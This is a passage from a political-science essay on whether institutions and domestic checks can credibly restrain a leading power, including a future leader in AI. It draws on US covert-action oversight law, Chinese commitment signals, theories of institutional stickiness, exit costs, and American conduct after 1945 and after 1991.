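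The rules on covert action are even looser. Covert action is an attempt by the United States to influence conditions abroad while intending to hide its role, and it would cover many kinds of sabotage by AI. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving an operation and before it begins. In what the law calls extraordinary circumstances, he can tell only eight congressional leaders. He can also give no advance notice if he later informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay, but Congress and the White House have disagreed about what that phrase means. After 180 days, he can keep withholding the details from the full committees by declaring that the extraordinary circumstances continue. Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. Even full notice would not give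 Congress a veto, because the law does not require the president to obtain the committees' consent.

Congressional elections on 3 November 2026 may change who operates these controls. Republicans, the president's party, held both houses before the campaign. If Democrats won either house, they would choose its committee chairs from January 2027, and those chairs could call company executives to testify, demand documents and put more of AI policy on the public record. The new majority could also bargain over the annual defence bill, the kind of legislation that carried the NATO provision. In Tsebelis's terms, a house that had mostly agreed with the president would become a veto player with quite different preferences.

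That would make existing law harder to change, which would help preserve the limits already in it. It would do much less to create new limits, because the president could veto a bill and each house would need a two-thirds vote to override him. In 2020, both houses voted to stop Trump from using force against Iran without authorisation. He vetoed the measure, and the Senate voted 49 to 44 to override him, far short of two-thirds.

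A treaty would still need votes from both parties to reach a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Few additional people would learn about covert action, since the eight congressional leaders briefed on it always include four from each party. Foreign governments would see more argument in Washington about AI, but the president would keep most of his freedom to act.

### Whether an authoritarian leader could signal restraint

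No legislature or court in China can overrule the Communist Party's leaders, so China cannot offer the same reassurance if it comes to lead in AI. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that some authoritarian leaders also face audience costs, because senior officials can punish or remove them. Her argument may have fit China when its leaders served limited terms, but it is less convincing under Xi Jinping, who had the presidential term limit removed in 2018 and has purged many senior officials.

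Beijing can also signal its intentions by allowing or preventing nationalist protests at home. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss contrasts its decision to allow large protests in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, with its decision to prevent them in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. Weiss interprets the 2001 decision as a sign that Beijing wanted to contain the dispute, and a politically risky one, because suppressing nationalists can make a government look weak at home. Other governments can infer from such a signal what Beijing wants during a crisis, but not what it will want in ten years.

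Conduct over many years can be more persuasive. Since 1964 China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades its small arsenal made the promise easier to believe. But the US Defense Department estimated that the arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 by 2024. No domestic body had to approve the expansion in public, and outsiders learned about some of it when researchers found new missile silos in commercial satellite images. The promise still stands, but China is now better able to break it. An AI build-up would be harder to track by satellite, since a photograph of a data centre does not show what the models inside can do.

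The experiment by Cebul and colleagues suggests that a record of restraint can help China as well as a democracy, though growing power would weaken the effect. Leeds and colleagues' findings suggest that foreign governments should worry most about a change in the groups that support the leadership. A Chinese promise might therefore be fairly reliable while the same coalition stays in charge, but much less reliable after a contested succession.

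A state without domestic veto points can also try to bind itself through outside checks. *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (2010) interprets joining that court as a way for governments to do this, since it lets outsiders prosecute their nationals for war crimes. More than a hundred states have joined, but China and the United States have not. For AI, China could do the equivalent by giving foreign inspectors access to its data centres and models, so that they could see what no Chinese legislature or newspaper would reveal. China would have to accept far more intrusion than it usually tolerates, and its leaders could still expel the inspectors, though doing so would at least warn other states that something had changed.

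## What makes an institution hard to leave

In the numerical example, the risen leader kept to the rules only if it lost more by leaving than the 0.13 it gained, but the example left out where a loss of that size would come from. Political scientists have suggested several sources, most of which grow over time. Rules can therefore outlast the balance of power that produced them. By the time a leader is strong enough to want different rules, its own companies and officials may have organised much of their work around the old ones.

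### Increasing returns

In a 2000 article, the political scientist Paul Pierson attributed this persistence to increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more attractive. Economists had used the idea to explain why a technology can keep its market after a better one appears. Pierson illustrated it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If the urn already holds 49 balls of each colour, drawing a red ball raises the chance only to about 50.5 per cent. The proportions eventually settle, but nobody can predict in advance what they will be, and early draws affect them far more than later ones.

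Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, summarises how scholars have applied this reasoning to institutions among states. Governments get better at using an institution with experience, and each gains more from following the rules as more of the others do, as with a technical standard. People also invest because they expect the rules to last, which gives them a reason to keep the rules.

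Pierson thought politics was even more prone to increasing returns than markets are. Bad policies don't face the kind of competition that can drive out bad products, and politicians rarely accept losses now for gains that will arrive after they leave office. One of his examples is a state pension that current workers pay for. Replacing it with individual savings accounts would make one generation pay for both its parents' pensions and its own, so it is very hard to persuade voters to accept the change.

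He was mainly explaining domestic policy, where courts and tax offices enforce the rules while people adapt to them. Nobody can make the strongest state keep to a treaty long enough for that adaptation to happen. Increasing returns therefore better explain why a leader stays in an institution it has used for decades than why it would stay in a new one.

### Where the costs come from

Governments often spend years negotiating an institution before it does anything. The conference that produced the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lasted from 1973 to 1982. A government that left an institution and wanted a new agreement would have to negotiate all over again, and the other states might ask for more. A calculating government should weigh that prospect but ignore the effort it has already spent, since leaving won't bring it back. Keohane, quoted by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, writes that institutions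 are "easier to maintain than to construct".

Once the rules are in force, firms and government agencies adapt to them. In 1965 the United States and Canada agreed to remove tariffs on most of the cars and parts that manufacturers shipped between them. Carmakers then reorganised their Canadian factories, which had been building many models in small numbers for Canada alone, to build a few models each for both countries. Bringing the tariffs back would have left both countries with factories designed for a market that no longer existed.

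Some domestic groups benefit from an institution's rules and will lobby to keep them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which created a market for American companies that made substitutes. In 2022 the US chemical industry supported an amendment that extended the protocol to another group of chemicals, and the Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27, a two-thirds majority that few environmental treaties get. The same companies would probably oppose a president who tried to leave the protocol.

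Leaving one agreement can also put others at risk. The 2020 trade agreement between the UK and the European Union allows the EU to end cooperation on policing and extradition if the UK leaves the European Convention on Human Rights. A British government that left the convention only because it objected to the human rights court's rulings on deportation could therefore lose this cooperation too. But overlapping agreements sometimes make leaving easier. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) cites research on states that left investment treaties but kept most of the legal protections because other treaties covered the same ground.

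An institution's staff have their own reasons to keep it going, and may look for new tasks when the old ones run out. A court may also continue a case after a state has left. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in March 2019, while the court's prosecutor was examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. The court kept its jurisdiction over crimes from the years of membership, and in March 2025 the Philippine authorities arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague. The court needed a government willing to arrest him, and by then he was out of office and his family had fallen out with his successor.

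Most organisations make a departing member wait six months to a year (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*). The delay gives the other members time to offer concessions or organise a response. North Korea showed both the use and the weakness of such a rule. In March 1993 it gave the three months' notice that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, but after talks with the United States it suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, claiming that it had only one day of notice left, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

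A state that leaves may have to build a substitute for what the institution provided. When the UK left the EU's system for registering chemicals, it set up its own, but much of the safety data belonged to companies that had paid to produce it. The British government estimated that buying or recreating the data would cost industry about £2 billion, and it has repeatedly postponed the deadlines for submitting it. A rich state could absorb a cost like this, but it would find it harder to replace an institution whose value comes from its members, because it would have to persuade other states to join the new one.

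### Sticky institutions and contracts

Ikenberry calls Keohane's theory of institutions "unsticky" because it treats institutions roughly as contracts that states sign to solve a problem and keep as long as they are worth having. His own theory borrows the idea of increasing returns. He thinks institutions change which groups have influence and what options a government has, so a state may stay in one that it would no longer agree to join. In 2000 he made the bold claim, harder to defend now, that ties among the advanced industrial democracies had become so deep that the cheating Keohane worried about either could not happen or would not matter.

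The contrast with Keohane is a little unfair, because he also expected institutions to outlast the conditions that produced them. But he was explaining why states keep an institution that still benefits them, while the leader in Ikenberry's account may have to stay in one it regrets joining.

To tell the two theories apart, one would need to find a state that kept obeying a rule after its interests had changed and the rule prevented something it wanted. The evidence of its interests would have to come from something other than its compliance. If a scholar concludes that staying in an institution was in a state's interest because the state stayed, no evidence could ever count against the contractual theory. Cabinet papers, election promises and failed attempts to change the rules are better evidence. The state would also need to keep obeying for some years, because governments don't reconsider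 every commitment as soon as their interests change.

Greece in 2015 comes close. The Syriza party won power in January by promising to end the spending cuts that European lenders had demanded, and in July 61 per cent of voters rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum. About a week later the government accepted terms at least as harsh, because refusing might have meant leaving the euro with its banks closed. A defender of the contractual theory could reply that most Greeks still wanted the euro, so their most important interest had not changed. The European Central Bank had also limited emergency lending to Greek banks, and nobody could easily apply that kind of pressure to a hegemon. Evidence for Ikenberry's theory would have to come from a leader that gave up something it wanted even though weaker states had much less power over it than the lenders had over Greece.

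### How often states leave and organisations die

States rarely leave international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 in data covering 534 organisations, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. In an earlier statistical analysis of 493 organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945, they found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or when others had already left. Nationalism made no systematic difference, although later researchers have disputed this.

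They also report that states don't carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to leave. Some of these threats end because they work, so the figure doesn't prove that institutions are too hard to leave. In 2018 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. It cancelled the withdrawal only because the other members changed the rules on what the United States paid, and the country is still a member.

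Declining states are more likely than rising ones to leave an institution. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute this to bargaining. A declining state wants to press its demands before it gets weaker, while a rising state can expect a better deal later. This fits the numerical example reasonably well, and it means that other states can learn very little from a rising leader's good behaviour about what it will do once it reaches the top.

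Organisations die more often than the idea of stickiness would suggest. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni collected data on 561 organisations that states created between 1815 and 2005, and found that 218 of them, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist by 2015, at an average age of 23. However, 61 had successors and another 40 merged into other bodies, so in nearly half the cases some of the work probably continued. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas don't count replacement or merger as death, and they found that 136 of 532 organisations, about a quarter, had died by 2014.

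*The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815, a much lower rate than among minor ones. Wars and other outside shocks are a leading cause of death, according to *What Kills International Organizations?* Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that security organisations die more often than average, while technical and scientific ones die less often. Technical bodies may last longer partly because they require less of their members. If so, their survival is weak evidence that they could restrain a powerful state.

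Some organisations survive without doing much. The political scientist Julia Gray reported in 2018 that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning. The rest were either dead or "zombies", her term for organisations that still exist in name but do little. One of her examples is the Arab Maghreb Union, which stopped meeting in 1994 and resumed only in 2012. A simple tally of living and dead organisations counts zombies as survivors even though they don't constrain anyone.

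### Survival without constraint

An organisation can also survive without keeping its strongest member. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that all of them survived. It later rejoined six. The organisations' durability may even have made leaving easier, because the United States could return a few years later if it wanted to. About half of all states that withdraw eventually go back.

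Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also tested whether withdrawals cause organisations to die. They found no general link, but withdrawals and deaths are both rare, and their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sixfold increase in the risk. The exit of a founding member raised the risk about fivefold, again with a wide margin of error. The exit of an economically powerful member appeared to reduce the risk to almost zero, probably only because no organisation in the data died in the year after such an exit. They also counted a state as powerful if it had one of the three largest economies in the organisation, so most of these states were far less dominant than a hegemon.

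Choi (2021) argues in *The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions* that security institutions cope best with a shift in power when they contain only one great power and their rules mainly restrict minor ones. This is a more worrying reason not to treat an institution's survival as evidence that it constrains powerful states. The Concert of Europe included all the great powers and tried to restrain them too, and it broke down in the Crimean War. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mostly stops weaker states from getting nuclear weapons, and NATO, in which one great power protects the rest, both survived the end of the Cold War.

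Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and Choi measures effectiveness by whether members cooperate on security, which they could do without restraining the strongest member. But if he is right, an institution may last because its leader never had to obey it. How long an institution has lasted would then be a poor measure of how well it binds a leader.

### A checklist of exit costs

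It is hard to tell from the statistics on organisations what a state loses by leaving, but there is some evidence on reputation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite one study that found states less likely to sign bilateral trade agreements in the year after they left an economic organisation. Another found that when a state leaves treaties, other governments ratify fewer treaties with it in the near future. These are average effects over short periods, and governments might well make an exception for a leader whose market they need.

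Other states may also follow a powerful member out instead of punishing it. The UK left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more states had left by 2017, though some may have left because they shared the UK's complaints, not because it had gone. A leader that expects others to follow it out will worry less about retaliation.

The checklist separates harms of leaving that other states must impose from those the leader would suffer anyway. Some harms fall in between because other states need only refuse to cooperate, which works if the leader still wants something from them. Harms that don't depend on other states may not be permanent, since a government can compensate the firms that lose out or persuade its legislature to change the law.

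| Exit cost | What the leader loses | Does it depend on other states' power to retaliate? |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted investment | Part of the value of factories, systems and skills built around the rules | No |
| Domestic opposition | Support from groups that gain from the rules | No, but it depends on those groups' influence at home |
| Domestic law | Time and political effort spent on getting past a legislature or court | No |
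| Lost membership | Shared information, services and a vote on future rules | No, though the leader must still value them |
| A replacement | Money and time spent on a new institution or agreement | Partly: other states can refuse to join, or ask for more |
| Notice period | Freedom to act at once, and often another year's dues | Partly: if the leader ignores the notice period, only other states can object |
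| Reputation | Future agreements that others decline to make | Partly: others need only refuse, but the leader must want the agreements |
| Court rulings | Money, or the freedom of officials to travel | Mostly: courts usually need governments to enforce their rulings |
| Linked agreements | Benefits that others cancel in response | Yes |
| Market access | Sales that others block with tariffs or bans | Yes |

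## Was the United States bound after 1945?

Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the founding of the institutions on which Ikenberry bases most of his argument. It came out of the war with by far the world's largest economy and the only nuclear weapons. If institutions have ever restrained a leading state, they should have restrained the United States in this period.

The cases that matter most are those where Washington wanted to do something, a rule prohibited it, and Washington held back. Even then, an ally's refusal to cooperate can have the same effect as a rule, without any institution.

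### Money and trade

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed to create the International Monetary Fund. The Fund would lend to members that ran short of foreign currency and oversee a system of mostly fixed exchange rates. The British economist John Maynard Keynes had proposed a much larger scheme, under which the United States might have had to extend as much as $23 billion in credit. The Americans rejected this and agreed to contribute $2.75 billion instead. This contribution, called a quota, also determined their voting power, since each member got 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of quota.

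| Member | Quota agreed in 1944 ($ million) | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,750 | 27,750 | 28.0% |
| Britain | 1,300 | 13,250 | 13.4% |
| Soviet Union | 1,200 | 12,250 | 12.4% |
| China | 550 | 5,750 | 5.8% |
| France | 450 | 4,750 | 4.8% |
| All 44 countries | 8,800 | 99,000 | 100% |

Changing the quotas or amending the Fund's articles required four-fifths of the votes, so the United States alone could block either. The Soviet Union never joined, which raised the American share to about 32 per cent. As that share fell in later decades, members raised the threshold for the most important decisions to 85 per cent, and the present American share of about 16.5 per cent is still enough to block them.

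The United States did accept some limits. It agreed to seek the Fund's approval before any large change in the dollar's value. It also accepted a "scarce currency" clause, which let other members restrict their purchases from a country if the Fund ran short of that country's currency and formally declared it scarce. The United States did not have enough votes to block such a declaration alone, and Europe was severely short of dollars for years, but the Fund never declared a currency scarce. Instead, it decided in 1948 that countries receiving Marshall aid should request dollars from it only in exceptional circumstances, as the United States wanted.

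Britain needed far more than the International Monetary Fund could lend it. President Truman had stopped wartime Lend-Lease aid in August 1945, and Keynes went to Washington hoping for a gift. He came home with a loan of $3.75 billion, nearly three times Britain's quota in the Fund, and another $650 million to settle the Lend-Lease accounts. Britain would pay 2 per cent interest and repay the money in fifty annual instalments from 1951. It also had to make sterling convertible for current trade within a year of the loan taking effect. It did so on 15 July 1947, lost dollars rapidly, and suspended convertibility on 20 August. The United States accepted the suspension. No institution had required it to impose a condition that Britain could not meet, or to drop that condition when it failed.

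The planned International Trade Organization would have limited the United States more. Fifty-three countries signed its charter in Havana in March 1948. Each member would have had one vote, although Washington had wanted votes weighted by economic size. American protectionists opposed the charter, as did business groups that wanted freer trade and thought it contained too many exceptions. In December 1950, Truman's administration gave up on getting it through Congress.

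That left the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries had concluded in 1947 as a stopgap. The United States applied it provisionally, by executive agreement, and could keep existing laws that conflicted with it. When Congress restricted dairy imports in 1951, the Netherlands complained, and the other members authorised it to limit its imports of American flour. The Dutch never did so. The restrictions stayed, and in 1955 the United States obtained a waiver with no time limit for its farm import controls. This is the clearest early case of a GATT rule conflicting with what Congress wanted, and it ended with the United States exempt from the rule.

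### The Security Council and NATO

The permanent members of the UN Security Council can each veto any substantive decision, and no amendment to the UN Charter can take effect without their ratification. The Charter forbids the United States to use force against other states except in self-defence or with the Council's authority, but the Council cannot act against an American violation unless the United States allows it. The veto was not negotiable. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the smaller states to show them what they would be doing if they rejected the veto.

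In *The Rules-Based International Order*, the historian Trachtenberg (2025) traces the idea behind the Council to a plan that had little to do with restraining powerful states. In May 1942, President Roosevelt told the Soviet foreign minister that four powers should police the world and that every other nation, including France, should be disarmed. Under this plan, the four powers could blockade a country that threatened the peace and bomb it if it still refused to comply.

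The real American concession in the Charter was giving the Soviet Union a veto too. In June 1950 the Council could authorise the defence of South Korea only because the Soviet delegate, who could have vetoed it, was boycotting the Council. He returned in August. In November the United States and its supporters passed a resolution letting the General Assembly recommend collective action, including the use of force, when a veto paralysed the Council. At that time Washington could count on a majority in the Assembly, and it did not need to use its own veto in the Council until 1970.

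In the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, the United States promised to help defend Europe, which the Senate had kept it from doing after the First World War. The promise was weaker than the Europeans wanted. The year before, five of them had signed a treaty in Brussels that obliged each to give an ally under attack "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". Leading senators would not accept anything that sounded like an automatic commitment to go to war. Under Article 5, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each then takes "such action as it deems necessary". The whole treaty is also subject to each country's constitutional processes, and any member may leave on a year's notice once the treaty has been in force for twenty years.

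The commitment soon went well beyond this wording. Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured a Senate committee in 1949 that the treaty would not require the United States to keep substantial numbers of troops in Europe. Two years later, after war broke out in Korea, the Senate approved sending four more divisions. But the alliance's supreme commander in Europe has always been an American. Trachtenberg adds that the United States set up a separate national command there so that it could act alone, which it thought the integrated NATO structure would not allow. In the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962, it consulted Britain and France about what to do if the three countries lost access to the city, but was prepared to act without its allies.

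Japan got a much weaker commitment. The 1951 security treaty gave the United States the right to keep forces in Japan but did not clearly oblige it to defend the country. It also let American troops put down internal riots if the Japanese government asked. Taken alone, this treaty probably gives little reason to describe the postwar order as binding.

### Whether consent shows that the terms were fair

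Ikenberry treats the willingness of weaker states to join as a sign that American restraint had reassured them. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber offers a less flattering explanation in *Ruling the World* (2000). A powerful state can sometimes go ahead with a new arrangement whether or not others join, and so remove the old arrangement that they preferred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old arrangement is worth 10 to a weaker state, staying outside the new one is worth 4, and joining it is worth 7. The state will join without being threatened, and may even seem enthusiastic, but it will be worse off by 3 than it was under the old arrangement. Gruber's main cases, including the North American Free Trade Agreement, are from later decades.

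British membership of the Bretton Woods institutions fits this quite well. Trachtenberg describes how Keynes, after a bruising meeting with American officials in March 1946, wrote an article condemning American policy and urging his government to stay out. Colleagues persuaded him not to publish it, because Britain had to join to get the loan. Keynes wrote to a former student that the Americans seemed to have no conception of international cooperation. But Britain had lost its earlier position mainly because of the war, and Washington could hardly have restored it.

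NATO fits Gruber's account badly. The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, pressed a hesitant American government to commit to the alliance, and the Europeans wanted a stronger commitment than they got. Evidently the same leader could gain partners in one field by offering them something and in another by leaving them no good alternative, so counting the states that joined is not enough to tell which happened.

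### Rules that hold in ordinary times

Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) explains how an institution can have real rules and still leave its strongest member in control. In his account, members follow the formal procedures most of the time, which gives weaker states a fair amount of influence. When the leader has something important at stake, it intervenes informally and gets its way. The other members tolerate this as long as it doesn't happen too often. Stone found that IMF borrowers favoured by the United States in the 1990s and early 2000s tended to get easier conditions, mainly when they were in serious trouble.

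The Suez crisis is an earlier example. In 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt with Israel, against American wishes. Britain began to lose its currency reserves and needed to draw on the Fund. The United States had little more than a quarter of the votes, too few to block a drawing by itself, but it made clear that it would not support one until Britain agreed to leave Egypt. Britain announced its withdrawal on 3 December, and a week later the Fund approved support worth $1.3 billion.

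Stone's theory allows for strategic restraint, since the leader must hold back in ordinary times to keep other states in the institution. It offers weaker states much less reassurance about emergencies, when they would most like the rules to protect them. A government could learn little about how the United States would behave in an emergency from years of its courteous conduct at board meetings.

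Schweller goes further and doubts that institutions can bind a hegemon at all. He argues that an institution controlled by the strong can bind weak states but not the strong themselves, while one independent of the strong has no means of binding them. The voting rules of the Fund and the Security Council make both look very much like instruments of the strong. But his argument leaves out what a leader would lose by leaving. A leader may control an institution and still find it hard to break, because it relies on the institution too.

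In *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), an exchange of letters, the political scientists Jervis, Nau and Schweller argued over whether institutions can restrain a major power. Robert Jervis agreed that an institution will not stop such a power once its leaders decide to break the rules. But he thought Schweller was looking at the wrong moment, because by the time a crisis comes, years of membership have already affected which weapons a state owns, what its officials are used to doing and which groups at home will object. He compared this with the Second World War, when armed forces that disliked chemical weapons had neglected them for so long that their governments found little to gain from using them.

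Jervis's best example from the alliance is that West Germany never acquired nuclear weapons, largely because NATO met its needs for security and status in other ways. In Trachtenberg's harsher version, the West Germans accepted non-nuclear status in 1963 because they feared what Washington might do. Both accounts are probably partly true, but in both the institution was restraining Germany rather than the United States. Jervis conceded that power and distance let the United States resist much of this influence, so he found Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry, except that he thought past cooperation had affected American willingness to keep troops in Europe.

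Schweller replied that Jervis's argument was almost impossible to disprove, because a defender could always claim that states would have broken more rules without the institution. He proposed testing whether members break the rules less often over time, even as the hegemon declines, as they should if institutions slowly change what states want. More frequent violations would mean that the institutions had only reflected the hegemon's power. The test is sensible, but it needs a hegemon in clear decline, and American power has declined slowly and unevenly enough for either side to say that the test cannot be applied yet.

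Schweller argued that other democracies did not resist American power because they saw American intentions as benign. Henry Nau replied that if intentions matter so much, the explanation must be that these countries shared democratic standards for the use of force, which both Ikenberry and Schweller had undervalued. Schweller answered that democracy is a poor guide to what a state will do, since the United States was isolationist before the Second World War and activist after it. The postwar record gives him some support, because the United States drove a hard bargain with Britain in 1945 and three years later began providing about $13 billion in Marshall aid, mostly as grants.

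### Whether anyone planned it

John Mearsheimer, a realist who thinks that states mainly pursue power to be safe, sees institutions as tools that great powers design to suit themselves and ignore when inconvenient. In *Bound to Fail* (2019), he argues that the Western order of the Cold War was a "bounded" order, which covered only part of the world and existed chiefly to compete with the Soviet Union. This explains NATO better than it explains Bretton Woods and the United Nations, which Washington designed while it still hoped to work with Moscow and which reserved places for the Soviet Union.

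Trachtenberg instead disputes the history. He finds no plan for a liberal order in the 1940s, only governments dealing with one problem after another. The IMF was largely dormant until the main European currencies became convertible at the end of 1958, when Europe's boom was already well under way. He cites the economist Douglas Irwin, who found that GATT did not liberalise trade particularly fast in its first decade. Jervis would answer that GATT's main effects came later, as growing trade created more supporters of trade. That is plausible, but it makes GATT a poor example of an institution that restrained the United States when its lead was greatest.

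Ikenberry has softened his position on whether the order was designed. His essay *A World of Our Making*, in Democracy Journal, describes the American turn to running an order as "not entirely deliberate". This does little to weaken the claim that institutions restrained the United States, because an unplanned rule can bind as well as a planned one. It weakens his account of the leader's motive more. If Washington drifted into restraint while trying to solve other problems, 1945 is weaker evidence that a leader at its peak will see the advantage of binding itself and choose to do it.

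In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), Ikenberry qualified the main claim of *After Victory* by separating a strong version from a weak one. In the strong version, the United States had tied itself so tightly into institutions that it could not leave. In the weak version, a president could try to leave but would not want to, and would face consequences if he did. Ikenberry calls the second Bush administration's conduct an extraordinary puzzle for the theory. *Reflections on After Victory* later described the first Trump administration's policy as a "radical assault" on the order, and it is hard to reconcile the strong version with a leading state that can assault its own order. The early record had already counted against that version, since the founders had written most of the exits into the agreements.

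### The limits that cost Washington something

The United States failed to get several things it badly wanted from its allies. In late 1950 it pressed for the rapid rearmament of West Germany and threatened to withhold combat troops from Europe if the allies refused. They resisted, and Washington changed course. It then backed a European Defence Community, a plan for a joint European army, which the French parliament rejected in 1954. Trachtenberg uses both cases against Ikenberry. He argues that the Americans gave way because they could not build a counterweight to Soviet power without the Europeans, not because NATO's rules stopped them. In his view, they therefore had to take even a militarily weak ally seriously.

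He is right about the rules, but he also supplies a reason to give NATO more credit. He thinks Ikenberry's strongest claim about the alliance is that it made American withdrawal less likely. He adds that this let countries such as France disagree with Washington without much fear of losing its protection. If so, the promise not to abandon Europe also made Europe harder to dominate, because it weakened Washington's best threat. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned of an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if the European Defence Community failed, but American troops stayed in Europe after it did.

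American troops stayed in Europe much longer than the alliance's first commander intended. General Dwight Eisenhower wrote in 1951 that the whole project would have failed if they were not home within ten years. He was president for eight of those years and still wanted to bring most of them back, but they were there when he left office. This is probably the best evidence that the alliance bound the United States, because keeping the troops there cost a great deal of money and the treaty's wording would have allowed him to withdraw them. However, the constraint was on the American freedom to leave.

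The dollar's convertibility into gold is the best case of a rule that limited how the United States could use its strength. Other governments could exchange their dollars for American gold, and by the 1960s they held more dollars than the gold stock could cover. Trachtenberg writes that American officials disliked the resulting pressure to ask foreign governments for help, restrict American investment abroad, and count the foreign-currency cost of stationing troops overseas. Unlike other countries, the United States could not easily devalue. He presents the officials' sense of being trapped as evidence that Bretton Woods was not a system of American hegemony. It is also the most favourable evidence in his article for the theory of binding, because Washington put up with a burdensome rule for about a decade, although it also pressed West Germany hard not to ask for gold and dropped the rule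 in 1971.

The Soviet threat complicates all of these cases. Ikenberry argues that the logic of the institutions came before the Cold War and was partly independent of it. The dates support him on Bretton Woods and the UN, but less so on American restraint. The institutions of 1944 and 1945 carefully protected American control, and the loan to Britain came with terms that Britain could not meet. The expensive concessions mostly came after 1947, when Washington had begun to fear that Western Europe would fall under Soviet influence. It gave grants instead of loans, let European governments discriminate against American goods, and sent troops.

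The Soviet threat helps explain why the Europeans could refuse American demands without being punished. Washington wanted their armies, industry and territory on its side, and could not have replaced them by becoming stronger itself. But the threat cannot fully explain why the United States bound itself in Europe, because it also feared communism in Asia and bound itself much less there.

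## American conduct without a rival after 1991

After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the Soviet threat could no longer explain why the United States accepted limits on its power. The years from then to 2008 are the nearest precedent for a leader without a peer. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, call such a state a "unipole" and give figures for the American lead. In 2004 the United States spent more than six times as much on military research as Germany, Japan, France and Britain combined. In 2006 it accounted for 46 per cent of the world's military spending. It spent only about 4 per cent of its national income on its armed forces, compared with nearly 10 per cent at the height of the Cold War.

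Ikenberry expected the United States to keep binding itself because he thought the logic of binding was partly independent of the Cold War. Realists expected it to shed its limits once it no longer had to hold allies together against Moscow, and expected the allies to drift away or arm against it. John Mearsheimer's warning that "we will soon miss the Cold War" is one of the forecasts that Brookings' *American Grand Strategy in the Age of Trump* judges to have mostly failed. But part of the realist prediction could be right even if the rest was wrong, since allies might stay with a leader that was throwing off its limits.

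### The rules Washington extended

In April 1998 the Senate voted 80 to 19 to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to NATO, and they joined in March 1999. In May 2003 it voted 96 to 0 to admit seven more countries, including the three Baltic states, which had been part of the Soviet Union. Ikenberry treats enlargement as institution-building that locked in the new members' reforms. The new members took on most of the obligations, such as putting their armed forces under civilian control and settling disputes with their neighbours. The United States promised to defend them, which seemed to demand little while Russia was weak. NATO estimated in 1997 that the first round would add about $1.5 billion to its common budgets over ten years, of which Washington would pay roughly a quarter.

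Russia had the most to fear from enlargement and got much weaker assurances. In a May 1997 agreement, NATO said it had no intention of putting nuclear weapons in the new member states and would not permanently station "substantial combat forces" there. Russia also got a council where it could object, but no veto. Deudney and Ikenberry (2017), in *Realism, Liberalism and the Iraq War*, summarise the view of realist critics that the United States rode "roughshod" over Russian objections. Russian leaders must have seen enlargement much more as expansion than as restraint.

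NATO's rules did stop the United States once. At a summit in Bucharest in April 2008, President George W. Bush wanted to start Ukraine and Georgia on the formal path to membership. Germany and France refused, and he couldn't outvote them because NATO admits members only by consensus. He had to settle for a statement that both countries would join, with no date.

The World Trade Organization, which opened in January 1995, put more serious limits on the United States. Under GATT, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. In the WTO, a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The loser then had to change its policy or face retaliation up to a value set by arbitrators. Washington had pressed for this because it brought many complaints and was tired of losers blocking the rulings. In return, it gave up much of its freedom to punish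 trading partners on its own judgement, a practice the Europeans and Japanese had particularly resented. Congress approved the agreement by 288 to 146 in the House and 76 to 24 in the Senate. Washington mostly worked within the rules for two decades, though it later disabled the system's appeals body.

The WTO's dispute system soon constrained the United States. In March 2002 Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. WTO judges ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American goods, choosing products from states that mattered in the 2004 election. Bush lifted the tariffs in December, more than a year early. American manufacturers that used steel had also complained, but the timing is hard to explain without the ruling and the threat of retaliation.

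Antigua and Barbuda, which has at most about 100,000 people, was less successful. It won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in December 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States kept the restrictions.

### Refusals and exits

During the same years the United States rejected, left or ignored several other rules.

| Rule | What the United States did | Whom the rule covered | What compliance would have cost Washington |
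|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol on climate | The Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution against such a deal, 95–0, in July 1997. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001. | Industrial countries, with no emissions limits for China or India | Cutting emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level |
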